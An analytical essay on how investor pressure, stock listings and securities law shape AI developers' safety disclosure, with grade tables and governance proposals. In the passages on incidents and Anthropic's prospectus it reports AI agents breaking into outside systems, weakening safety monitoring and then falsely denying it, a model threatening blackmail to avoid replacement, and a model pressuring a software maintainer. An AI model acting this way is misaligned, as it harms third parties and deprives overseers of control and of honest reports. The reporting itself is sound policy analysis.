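| Anthropic considers a release before its listing, 2026 | Anonymous report with three sources | A rival's product and investors' reaction to it |

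Rivals appear in almost every row and investors in only one. The table may understate investors' influence, because a company can say openly that it has to keep up with rivals but would be embarrassed to admit that it tested less to please shareholders.

The two pressures are also connected, as the last row shows. Three sources told Reuters in September 2026 that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter Astra before its stock market listing. Potential investors were asking whether OpenAI was taking Anthropic's customers. The competition from OpenAI mattered partly because Anthropic was about to sell shares. One source said that Anthropic was evaluating the new model's safety as part of the decision. The company declined to comment.

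A developer that believes powerful AI will arrive soon might hurry even if it had no investors. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave an example with invented probabilities. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it gets there first and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Even if the company feared a disaster, it would expect stopping alone to make one more likely. Every developer can make this argument about itself, which weakens it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists overconfident founders and an "existential" race for market share as separate reasons why AI developers may take too little care. When each company judges the danger for itself, the one that underestimates it most is likely to move fastest.

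The same belief can also be a reason to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, and that safety work needed time to catch up. But he wanted rivals to slow down too. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October filing that the company would not slow down on its own, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its research. The six-week training delay a month later was a small exception to the first conclusion.

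Investors care mostly about products that earn money, so their pressure should show up in release dates. They have less reason to hurry a model used only for internal research. A developer racing to build powerful AI first would hurry its training and internal research even if it sold nothing. Anthropic restricted general releases in November while its smaller-scale research continued, which suggests that investors were not setting its priorities then.

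The stock market's reaction weakly supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). If shareholders had badly wanted speed, the price should have fallen. But this was one morning's trading, and in the same essay Amodei also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors.

OpenAI has reduced one source of investor pressure by delaying its public listing. Sam Altman said in September that concerns about AI safety made 2026 a bad time to go public. In November he still complained of a "race dynamic in the fog of war" among developers, NPR reports, so he evidently didn't think staying private had removed competitive pressure.

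Google DeepMind would be a useful comparison because Alphabet funds its work and it has no funding rounds of its own. If DeepMind tests its models as briefly as OpenAI and Anthropic do, those companies' dependence on outside money is probably not the main reason for their short testing. If DeepMind regularly tests models of similar capability for longer, outside money becomes a more likely cause.

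## What do AI developers disclose about safety, and what do they leave out?

Much of the evidence about hurried testing comes from leaks, because developers largely decide for themselves what to publish about their safety work.

### Why tell, and why not?

AI companies have reasons to withhold test results that reveal a danger. The results can become evidence in court if a company releases the model anyway and somebody gets hurt. They can also put off customers, or investors during a funding round. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives more defensible reasons for not publishing safety work. Explaining how a safeguard works may help people get round it. Some safety techniques also make models more useful, so publishing them helps rivals and perhaps foreign governments.

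Companies publish safety research because a reputation for safety helps them recruit researchers and win customers, and because regulators may demand some of the work. Their choice of topics seems to follow these incentives. Of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues found from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, 31 were about training models on human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful. None was about controlling an AI that might be working against its developer. The count covers only published papers, so it doesn't show everything the companies worked on.

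Economic theory gives a stronger reason to expect openness. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that when a company could prove its quality at no cost, buyers take its silence as a sign of low quality. Suppose ten developers have safety scores from 1 to 10 that customers cannot see. If all ten stay silent, customers assume an average of 5.5, so developers with a 6 or better gain by publishing. Customers then assume that the remaining five average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 gain by publishing too. This continues until only the worst developer is silent, and customers can infer its score.

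The argument fails if publishing is costly. It also fails if customers can't tell whether a silent company has any results to hide. In that case, a developer that never ran a test looks the same as one that hid the result, and developers may prefer not to run the test.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on both their safety practices and what they disclose. The institute, a nonprofit, gathers evidence on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts give letter grades in six areas, weighing the evidence as they see fit. The overall score is the average of these grades, on a scale where A+ is 4.3, C is 2.0 and F is 0.

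| Developer | Overall score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade for sharing information, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 0.88 | D- | D | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D- |
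| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | D- |

Four of the eight companies graded in both editions got a lower grade in 2026, and only Meta got a higher one. The leaders have improved over a longer period. In the first edition, Anthropic's C was the best of six grades and Meta failed, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

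Some of the recent fall may come from changes to the index, which added indicators on serious incidents and military work. The institute also has its own agenda. It gives companies credit for answering its survey, which xAI skipped for the first time in 2026, and for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* lists that statement among the institute's projects. The grades use evidence up to June 3, 2026, so they don't reflect the incidents that OpenAI disclosed that summer and autumn.

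Reviewers cannot verify what companies tell them, or easily tell whether a company that discloses little is also doing little about safety. Candour can even hurt a company's reputation. OpenAI was the only developer to explain how the timing of outside testing related to its own staff's use of new models. It revealed that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use, and the Future of Life Institute criticised it for that. Developers that did not explain this may have done the same or worse.

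The Future of Life Institute's index is meant to discourage AI developers from staying silent about safety. The institute hopes that public, comparable grades will create enough reputational pressure to offset the commercial rewards for neglecting safety.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only disclosure. A company can earn one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. These cover its training data, computing power, risk tests and how people use its model, so the index covers much more than safety.

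| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The 2025 figures for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral are each company's 2024 score minus the decline that Wan and colleagues report. IBM scored highest in 2025, with 95.

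The drop in the average score overstates how much less companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's summary of its results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the 2025 edition set stricter standards for several indicators. Only 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. Researchers had to gather the evidence for the others, including Anthropic, and may have missed some of it. But some of the decline is real, because a few companies stopped publishing information they had published before.

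Most companies say which risks they tested for. They rarely give enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests, and none adequately discloses how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the test questions can look safer or more capable than it is.

### What safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

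A framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Low scores are still partly to be expected, because nuclear power has had decades to develop its rules. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development.

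The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, not whether they keep those promises, so a careful company with a short document could score poorly. Vague wording also has a legal advantage. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and a vague commitment, such as a promise to consider something, is hard to break.

### Models released before their safety reports

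In 2025 three developers released important models without a system card. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25 but did not publish its six-page report until April 16. It had called the March version experimental, but people were already using it, so any risk of misuse began with that release. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking a promise about openness it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

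OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a system card because the model was not at the frontier. This rule is reasonable if earlier tests on a stronger model cover the same dangers. But OpenAI itself decides which models count as frontier models, and outsiders have no report they can use to check that decision.

xAI had no such excuse for Grok 4, which Elon Musk presented as the smartest AI in the world on July 9. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the missing report in public. xAI published one dated August 20, six weeks after the launch. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* describes xAI as sharing no information about its models' risks or how it reduces them, which seems too harsh if it covers the period after that report.

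All three companies published safety reports more promptly for their next major models. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google and xAI published reports with Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 in November. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so publishing one late may now be illegal.

AI developers have improved the timing of their safety reports more than the contents. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, which had no data on whether its models could speed up AI research. Reviewers also found Google DeepMind's reports less detailed than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial to measure how much the model under review helped people do harm.

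### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its safety disclosures, if they are free to speak. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned.

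Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose was worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises not to criticise it.

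OpenAI's dependence on private funding made the threat more effective. Its employees could not sell their shares on a stock exchange and had to wait for sales organised by the company. OpenAI could therefore punish a critic by leaving them out of the next sale, without taking back any shares. Employees had more to lose by speaking as investors valued the company more highly.

On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that companies knew far more about the dangers of their systems than they were required to disclose. Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories did not involve any. They asked companies to stop suppressing criticism about risks, to let staff report concerns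 anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish those who went public after other routes had failed.

Anthropic dropped non-disparagement clauses from its severance agreements in July 2024. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after press reports about its exit agreements. In mid-2025 it was the only company to have published such a policy in full, according to an earlier edition of the AI Safety Index. Anthropic has since published its policy in full too.

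The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of companies' whistleblowing policies out of ten in 2026. Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0, and the rest scored 0.5 or less. No company publishes figures on how many reports it receives or what happens to them, so outsiders can't tell whether the reporting channels work. A company with a decent policy can still silence critics. Meta won an emergency ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

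### Three months before Australia knew

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can act by itself, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to a November report by the Australian magazine Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

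These dates do not establish when OpenAI found out. If it knew in June, it withheld information from a government for about three months about an attack on that government's own system. If it didn't know, its monitoring missed a break-in for much of that time. Both possibilities are worrying, but only the first would be a failure of disclosure. In July, OpenAI told the public about its models' attack on Hugging Face, while Australia still didn't know about the attack on Medicare.

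OpenAI has since become much more open about what its agents do wrong. Fortune reported that the company had published 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June. On October 20 it disclosed two more, ABC News reported, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, which suggests it did not make the disclosure just to look good.

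Anthropic has also published embarrassing results. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that, in an invented scenario, the model often threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. That November, the company announced that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to try to hack about 30 organisations. In October 2026, it published an assessment of a test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, behaviour Anthropic called "a severe form of dishonesty".

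The blackmail result is the best evidence that Anthropic will volunteer bad news, because the company ran the test itself and could have kept the result private. Anthropic could not have hidden the Mythos result, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran that test and published its own account. Even bad news can have commercial value, since a story about a cunning model makes the model seem powerful and its developer careful.

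Published incident counts are a poor way to rank developers. A company with 19 cases may have worse agents than a company with three, look harder for problems, or publish more of what it finds. A fair comparison would need a common definition of an incident, the number each company found, and how much its agents were used. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that a US government task force ordered work on incident reporting in October, which might eventually produce a common definition.

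Developers share some safety information with competitors but not with the public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to tell one another about certain threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The forum said in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but it didn't say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident were involved.

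### Does ownership explain the differences?

The next table lists developers in the same order as the 2026 AI Safety Index and shows who controlled each one when the institute collected its evidence, before Anthropic's founders gained their extra votes.

| Developer, highest score first | Who had most control | Country | Founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | United States | 2021 |
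| OpenAI | Nonprofit foundation | United States | 2015 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's founders | Britain; American parent | 2010 |
| Meta | Founder | United States | 2004 |
| Zhipu AI | Shareholders; founders' group the largest bloc | China | 2019 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba's senior partners, who nominate most directors | China | 2009 |
| xAI | Founder | United States | 2023 |
| DeepSeek | Founder | China | 2023 |
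| Mistral | Not public | France | 2023 |

The two developers whose boards answer to a body with a public mission ranked first and second. If the ranking were random, two companies chosen in advance would take the top two places one time in 36. This seems to be good evidence for mission-based control.

But Anthropic and OpenAI also share a San Francisco base and a founding concern about the dangers of AI, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Each trait fits the top of the table as well as ownership does. Company age fits the bottom even better, since the three lowest-scoring companies were all founded in 2023, a pattern that would occur by chance once in 84 times. Country also matters, or at least the reviewers' familiarity with its customs, since no Chinese company ranked above fifth and Chinese developers rely less on voluntary public promises.

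More statistical analysis would not separate the effects of control, size, age, country and leadership on disclosure. Even if each factor had only two possible values, they could combine in 32 ways, and nine companies can cover at most nine of them. No other developer resembles Anthropic in everything except its trust, or xAI in everything except Musk's involvement.

The AI Safety Index is also slightly circular as evidence, because companies score higher on one of its indicators if their legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. This makes little difference to the ranking. Without the governance area, the other five letter grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta.

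The case for mission-based control is weaker on disclosure alone. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a B- for sharing information, and Google scored higher than OpenAI in the transparency index, 41 to 35. Founder control does not produce consistent results either, since founder-controlled companies scored 41, 32, 31 and 14.

Companies that rely on outside investors can still be transparent. Writer and AI21 Labs, two start-ups funded by private investors, ranked just behind IBM in the 2025 index. These three and Amazon, which all sell mainly to businesses, averaged 68 points, compared with about 29 for the other nine companies. Business customers can ask for information before they sign a contract, which may give companies a stronger incentive to disclose than anything in their charters. However, none of the top three was competing to build the most capable models, so they may also have had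 fewer secrets to protect.

Stanford HAI concludes from such wide differences that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. This is probably right, but ownership could still matter, because owners and the directors they elect help set a company's priorities.

Following the same company over time removes some of these problems. Mark Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout, yet its transparency score rose from 54 to 60 and then fell to 31, while its grade in the AI Safety Index rose from F in 2024 to D+ in 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute linked Meta's greater attention to severe risks with a change in its AI leadership. So disclosure can change a lot while control stays the same, although Zuckerberg also chose the new leaders. OpenAI's grade in the AI Safety Index was still C+ in the winter 2025 edition, which already took account of its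 restructuring, and fell to C in the next edition. The new indicators and a worsening record on alleged harm to users could explain that fall just as well as the removal of the cap on investors' returns.

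## Does a stock market listing improve safety disclosure?

Selling shares to the public limits a developer's freedom to keep quiet about safety, because investors who lose money can sue a company that misled them.

### What securities law adds

The strictest rules apply to the prospectus. If it misstates a material fact or omits one it should have included, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company without proving intent to deceive. An investor who paid Anthropic's offering price of $83 and later sold at $60 could claim up to $23 a share, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause. Investors bought more than $80 billion of shares in the offering, so a serious omission could have been very expensive.

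A listed company must file annual and quarterly reports, as well as a short report called Form 8-K within four business days of certain events, such as the departure of its chief executive. It does not have to publish every material fact immediately. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if the omission makes something the company said misleading.

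Investors can sue a company for describing a known problem as a mere possibility, or for not mentioning it. Google discovered in 2018 that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, but Alphabet told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let investors sue in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. So a developer whose models have already broken into other organisations' computers takes a legal risk if it tells investors only that this might happen.

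All these rules depend on materiality. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an uncertain event's materiality depends on how likely it is and how large it would be for the company. Suppose an accident costs other people $10 billion and costs the developer $1 billion in lawsuits, fines and lost customers. The developer's loss would obviously be material if the company were worth $2 billion, since it would be half the company's value. For Anthropic, worth about $1.6 trillion in November 2026, the same loss would be 0.06% of its value, which is less than many share prices move on an ordinary day.

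A larger developer can therefore do more damage to outsiders before investors have a financial reason to care. The test also covers more than direct losses, since an accident that cost the company little might still worry investors if it suggested that the company was losing control of its models.

### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, the section listing what could go wrong, ran to 69,800 words. Meta's ran to 15,600. But length is a poor measure of danger, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words.

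*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told them that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to keep it under control. Models have also become better at concealing their aims, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how well aligned they are. The company added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

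Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

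Some of the warnings concern the cost of caution. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic warns buyers that its directors must weigh interests besides those of shareholders, so shareholders who later object to an expensive delay can't easily claim they weren't warned.

Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After this refusal, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the dispute could harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases, regardless of how the court cases end.

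But a reputation for caution can also be worth money. According to an article in The State of AI, warnings about extinction used to have little downside for Anthropic and helped it stand out from competitors and recruit staff. The article says one researcher, Coxon, joined in 2026 because of the company's reputation for safety and later said that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while rivals were moving ahead. Anthropic presented even its listing as a step towards reducing AI's risks, according to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

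### How much are the warnings worth?

The best argument for the prospectus is that Anthropic is legally liable for these statements, since it is easier to sue over a prospectus than over a blog post. No other frontier AI developer is known to have told investors as much about the dangers of its own models, so this is probably the fullest safety disclosure that securities law has produced.

It is harder to say how much of it was new. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, had already described three of the four break-ins. The company began looking for them after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, and found them by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. It missed some transcripts in that scan. In August it found a fourth break-in among them, which it described in September in *An alignment assessment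 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet.

The listing may still have influenced those reports. Anthropic had sent the SEC its draft prospectus in June, so by July it had reason to expect it would have to tell investors about the break-ins anyway. OpenAI's example is the more obvious cause, since Anthropic named it as the reason for its search.

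On November 2, Anthropic added a sentence about possibly reaching its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. This addition is better evidence that the listing mattered. The company based it on internal estimates that outsiders couldn't see. Rijo describes the amendment as an update of the accounts rather than a reply to questions from the SEC, so Anthropic may have decided for itself that investors needed to know.

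The main objection is that lawyers write risk factors to protect the company. When a forecast turns out to be wrong, courts are more likely to dismiss a lawsuit if the company gave specific warnings alongside it. The warnings also don't commit the company to any safety measures. NPR reports that Anthropic told investors there was no assurance that its safeguards would prove adequate, which is honest but doesn't oblige the company to run any tests.

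A warning that something "could" happen is also almost impossible to prove false, because it is true whether the chance is one in a million or one in four. According to Nolan, Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and an investor would learn far more from that range than from the word "could". Anthropic's voluntary reports are more useful in this respect. In a risk report in August, the company raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" for the danger that a model tampers with systems it can access, and gave the break-ins as the reason, according to SiliconANGLE.

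Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic's prospectus was alarming or bland. Mills calls the risk factors the wildest in the history of IPOs. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He complains that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. Both can be right, because Mills is comparing the document with other companies' prospectuses and Mowshowitz is comparing it with what Anthropic and its staff say elsewhere. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful for judging whether the company's public safety claims are sincere.

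### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus had 38 pages of risk factors, according to its table of contents, compared with about 94 in Anthropic's. SpaceX's 38 pages also had to cover its rocket and satellite businesses.

SpaceX named two features of Grok as risks: a "Spicy" mode that makes sexual images and videos, and an "Unhinged" mode in which the chatbot is deliberately combative. It said they could lead to explicit content, misinformation and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", according to Gizmodo. Users had already made such images on an enormous scale by then, so the company was describing something that had already happened as a possibility. SpaceX did warn investors that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into the images, according to Satter, Wang and Dastin, who saw an earlier draft for Reuters.

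*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that SpaceX also disclosed setting aside more than $500 million for possible losses in lawsuits, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images. Accounting rules require a company to record a loss when it is probable and the company can estimate it. The figure covers other disputes too, but developers rarely publish an estimate of losses that may include harm from their own AI. Musk's company had published much less about safety than its rivals, and securities law made it reveal something that voluntary reports usually leave out.

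What investors asked for next shows the limits of a listing as a way to improve safety disclosure. SOC Investment Group complained in a letter that SpaceX's filing left out information about xAI. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a concern about whether SpaceX had tested xAI's assets for a loss of value. That information matters to shareholders but would reveal little about whether Grok is safe.

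Days before the listing, a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, alleged in a lawsuit that the company had dismissed him for raising safety concerns, including that Grok might spread information about weapons of mass destruction. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes the case. Neither company had commented when the report was published, and the allegations are unproven.

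### A separate risk statement for the public

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, argues that a prospectus covers the harm AI could do to shareholders but omits the harm it does to everyone else. He proposes a second document. Anthropic's filing also lists the company's candour about AI's dangers as a risk, because people might use its statements against it in court.

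Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a "Public Risk Statement" covering harm to third parties. With the charity Oxfam, he has built a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed and what remedies exist. He suggests comparing the prospectus with this register to find risks that the prospectus leaves out or barely covers. For example, Anthropic mentioned people's overreliance on AI once and did not mention the loss of professional skills. In the Public Risk Statement, Anthropic would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

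As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically under Delaware law on how it has served the people it affects, and the proposal could build on that duty. Chakravorti says Anthropic's reports describe effort rather than results.

The proposal addresses the right problem, but some of its examples, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic text, fit it badly. Anthropic did not cause either harm, so a statement about its own products would not have covered them. A public statement would be most useful for harm that only the developer can measure. For example, it could report how often the developer's agents enter systems without permission. The statement would also need an enforcer, because shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus but members of the public have no equivalent right over a risk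 statement that a company volunteers.

### Lessons from cybersecurity reporting

Another approach is to make the existing reports more specific. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) argue that investors lack useful information about AI even though it now contributes substantially to companies' results and risks. They base their proposal on a 2023 cybersecurity rule that requires a listed company to report a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to describe its defences every year.

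Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to explain which AI events are material, add an AI-incident item to Form 8-K, require a standing section on AI in annual reports, and punish companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Companies now have to guess where to report an AI event. Most use a voluntary, catch-all item, according to WJLTA's *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*.

The table shows roughly how the current rules would treat four events at a listed developer.

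| Event | Does the developer have to file a Form 8-K? |
|---|---|
| The chief executive leaves | Yes |
| Hackers steal customers' data from the developer | Yes, if the theft is material |
| The developer's model breaks into a stranger's computers | Not under the cybersecurity item, unless the developer's own systems or data are also at risk |
| A test reveals a dangerous new capability | No specific item |

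The third row describes what OpenAI's agent did to Australia's Medicare portal. The cybersecurity rule covers breaches of a company's own systems, so it would probably not have required OpenAI to report this one even if the company had been listed. An AI-incident item could fill that gap, but only for material incidents. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor, and OpenAI's investors had valued it at $852 billion, so the company could have argued that the breach was not material to them.

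Vague standards have also caused problems in cybersecurity disclosure. Some companies used the new item to report incidents they had not found to be material, and in 2024 an SEC official asked them to report those elsewhere so that investors could tell which incidents were material. AI developers would face the same uncertainty with less experience to guide them.

The proposal covers some dangers better than others. Its two lead authors, Strauss and O'Reilly, argued in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (2025) that there are two competing stories about AI risk, and that the one about a runaway superintelligence does not belong in corporate filings. A year later Anthropic included both in its filing. The break-ins make the two harder to separate, because they were ordinary security incidents as well as cases of models acting outside the limits their developers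 intended.

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, explain how their boards oversee it and report material uses, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But in May 2026 the SEC proposed asking companies for less, by letting them report every six months instead of every three and applying the full rules to fewer of them, according to University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2026). Six months is a long time in AI, given that Anthropic updated its warning about accelerating progress after one week.

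### The pressure of a daily share price

A listing may improve disclosure while making safe decisions harder. Investors repriced Anthropic every few months before November 2026. They now do so throughout the day, and thousands of employees can see how each announcement affects their wealth. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told NPR that the new riches would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

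The revenue lost to a delay shouldn't move Anthropic's share price much, because the most expensive six-week delay in the earlier calculation cost $1.24 billion, less than 0.1% of the company's market value. A large fall would have to come from investors inferring that the model was in serious trouble, for example, or that a rival was about to overtake the company. Anthropic could reduce that fear by explaining the delay, so in this case good disclosure would also limit how much caution lowers the share price. The rise in Anthropic's shares on the day it postponed training weakly supports this.

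Shareholders in a listed company also can't take their money back. If they dislike a delay, they can sell their shares to somebody else, which lowers the share price but doesn't reduce Anthropic's cash. Amodei made a similar argument on the day of the listing, when he said that a stronger financial position strengthened the company's resolve to do the right thing.

The main test of whether listing improves Anthropic's safety disclosure will come when the company is about to miss a forecast, because other listed companies have had more injuries in that situation. At the start of December it had been public for only about two weeks, and its first annual report is not due until 2027.

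### Why OpenAI postponed its listing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion from the same safety concern and ruled out a 2026 listing. He told Fortune that OpenAI had to be free to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

Safety was probably not OpenAI's only reason for delaying its listing. The New York Times had reported in June that the company was leaning towards waiting until 2027, and that SpaceX's listing was a major consideration. SpaceX's shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. Ma adds that markets were unsettled in June and still were in September. OpenAI could also afford to wait after its funding round that spring.

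By staying private, OpenAI avoids not only a daily share price but also the need to publish a prospectus and accept liability for it. OpenAI's 2026 incidents would have made that prospectus especially informative.

Strauss and colleagues propose closing this gap by reversing parts of the JOBS Act, a 2012 law that made it easier for large companies to stay private. Before then, a company with more than $10 million in assets generally had to start filing public reports once it had 500 registered shareholders, which was one reason Google listed in 2004. The law raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors, and stopped counting employees who received shares as pay. Under the old rule, a developer with thousands of employee shareholders might have to publish its accounts and risk factors even if it never sold shares to the public.

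## What could boards and investors change themselves?

Outsiders can learn about a danger through disclosure, but somebody inside the company still has to act on it. Boards and investors could make that more likely without waiting for a new law. Most of the evidence for the proposals below comes from theory and from other industries.

### A board committee of safety experts

Directors who know little about AI may not recognise a dangerous decision. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes a board committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety from universities, AI laboratories or elsewhere in industry. The committee would recommend a set of compliance rules to the full board, require regular audits and consult experts inside and outside the company. It would resemble the audit committee that oversees a listed company's accounts.

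Fan and Nguyen want state corporate law to require this committee, but a board could create one voluntarily. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, which is a stronger power than the proposed committee would have. Anthropic's safety and risk committee would not meet Fan and Nguyen's standard, because its two members in October 2026 were a drug company's chief executive and a former White House official.

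The proposal covers start-ups, and Fan and Nguyen accept that it would cost these companies money they need for building models. In *Governing the Wild West of AI*, Blanding reports that Fan argued in 2016 for governance requirements that begin once a company reaches a certain size. The number of employees would be a poor measure of an AI developer's size, since Anthropic had only about 40 when it had already raised $704 million, according to Weiss in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. A threshold based on computing power or model capabilities would correspond more closely to the danger.

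Three independent experts could also form a majority on a small board, as they would have under Anthropic's 2024 charter, which provided for five directors. Founders who adopted the proposal at such a company would give up control of the board. That makes the proposal a more serious safeguard, but few founders are likely to adopt it voluntarily.

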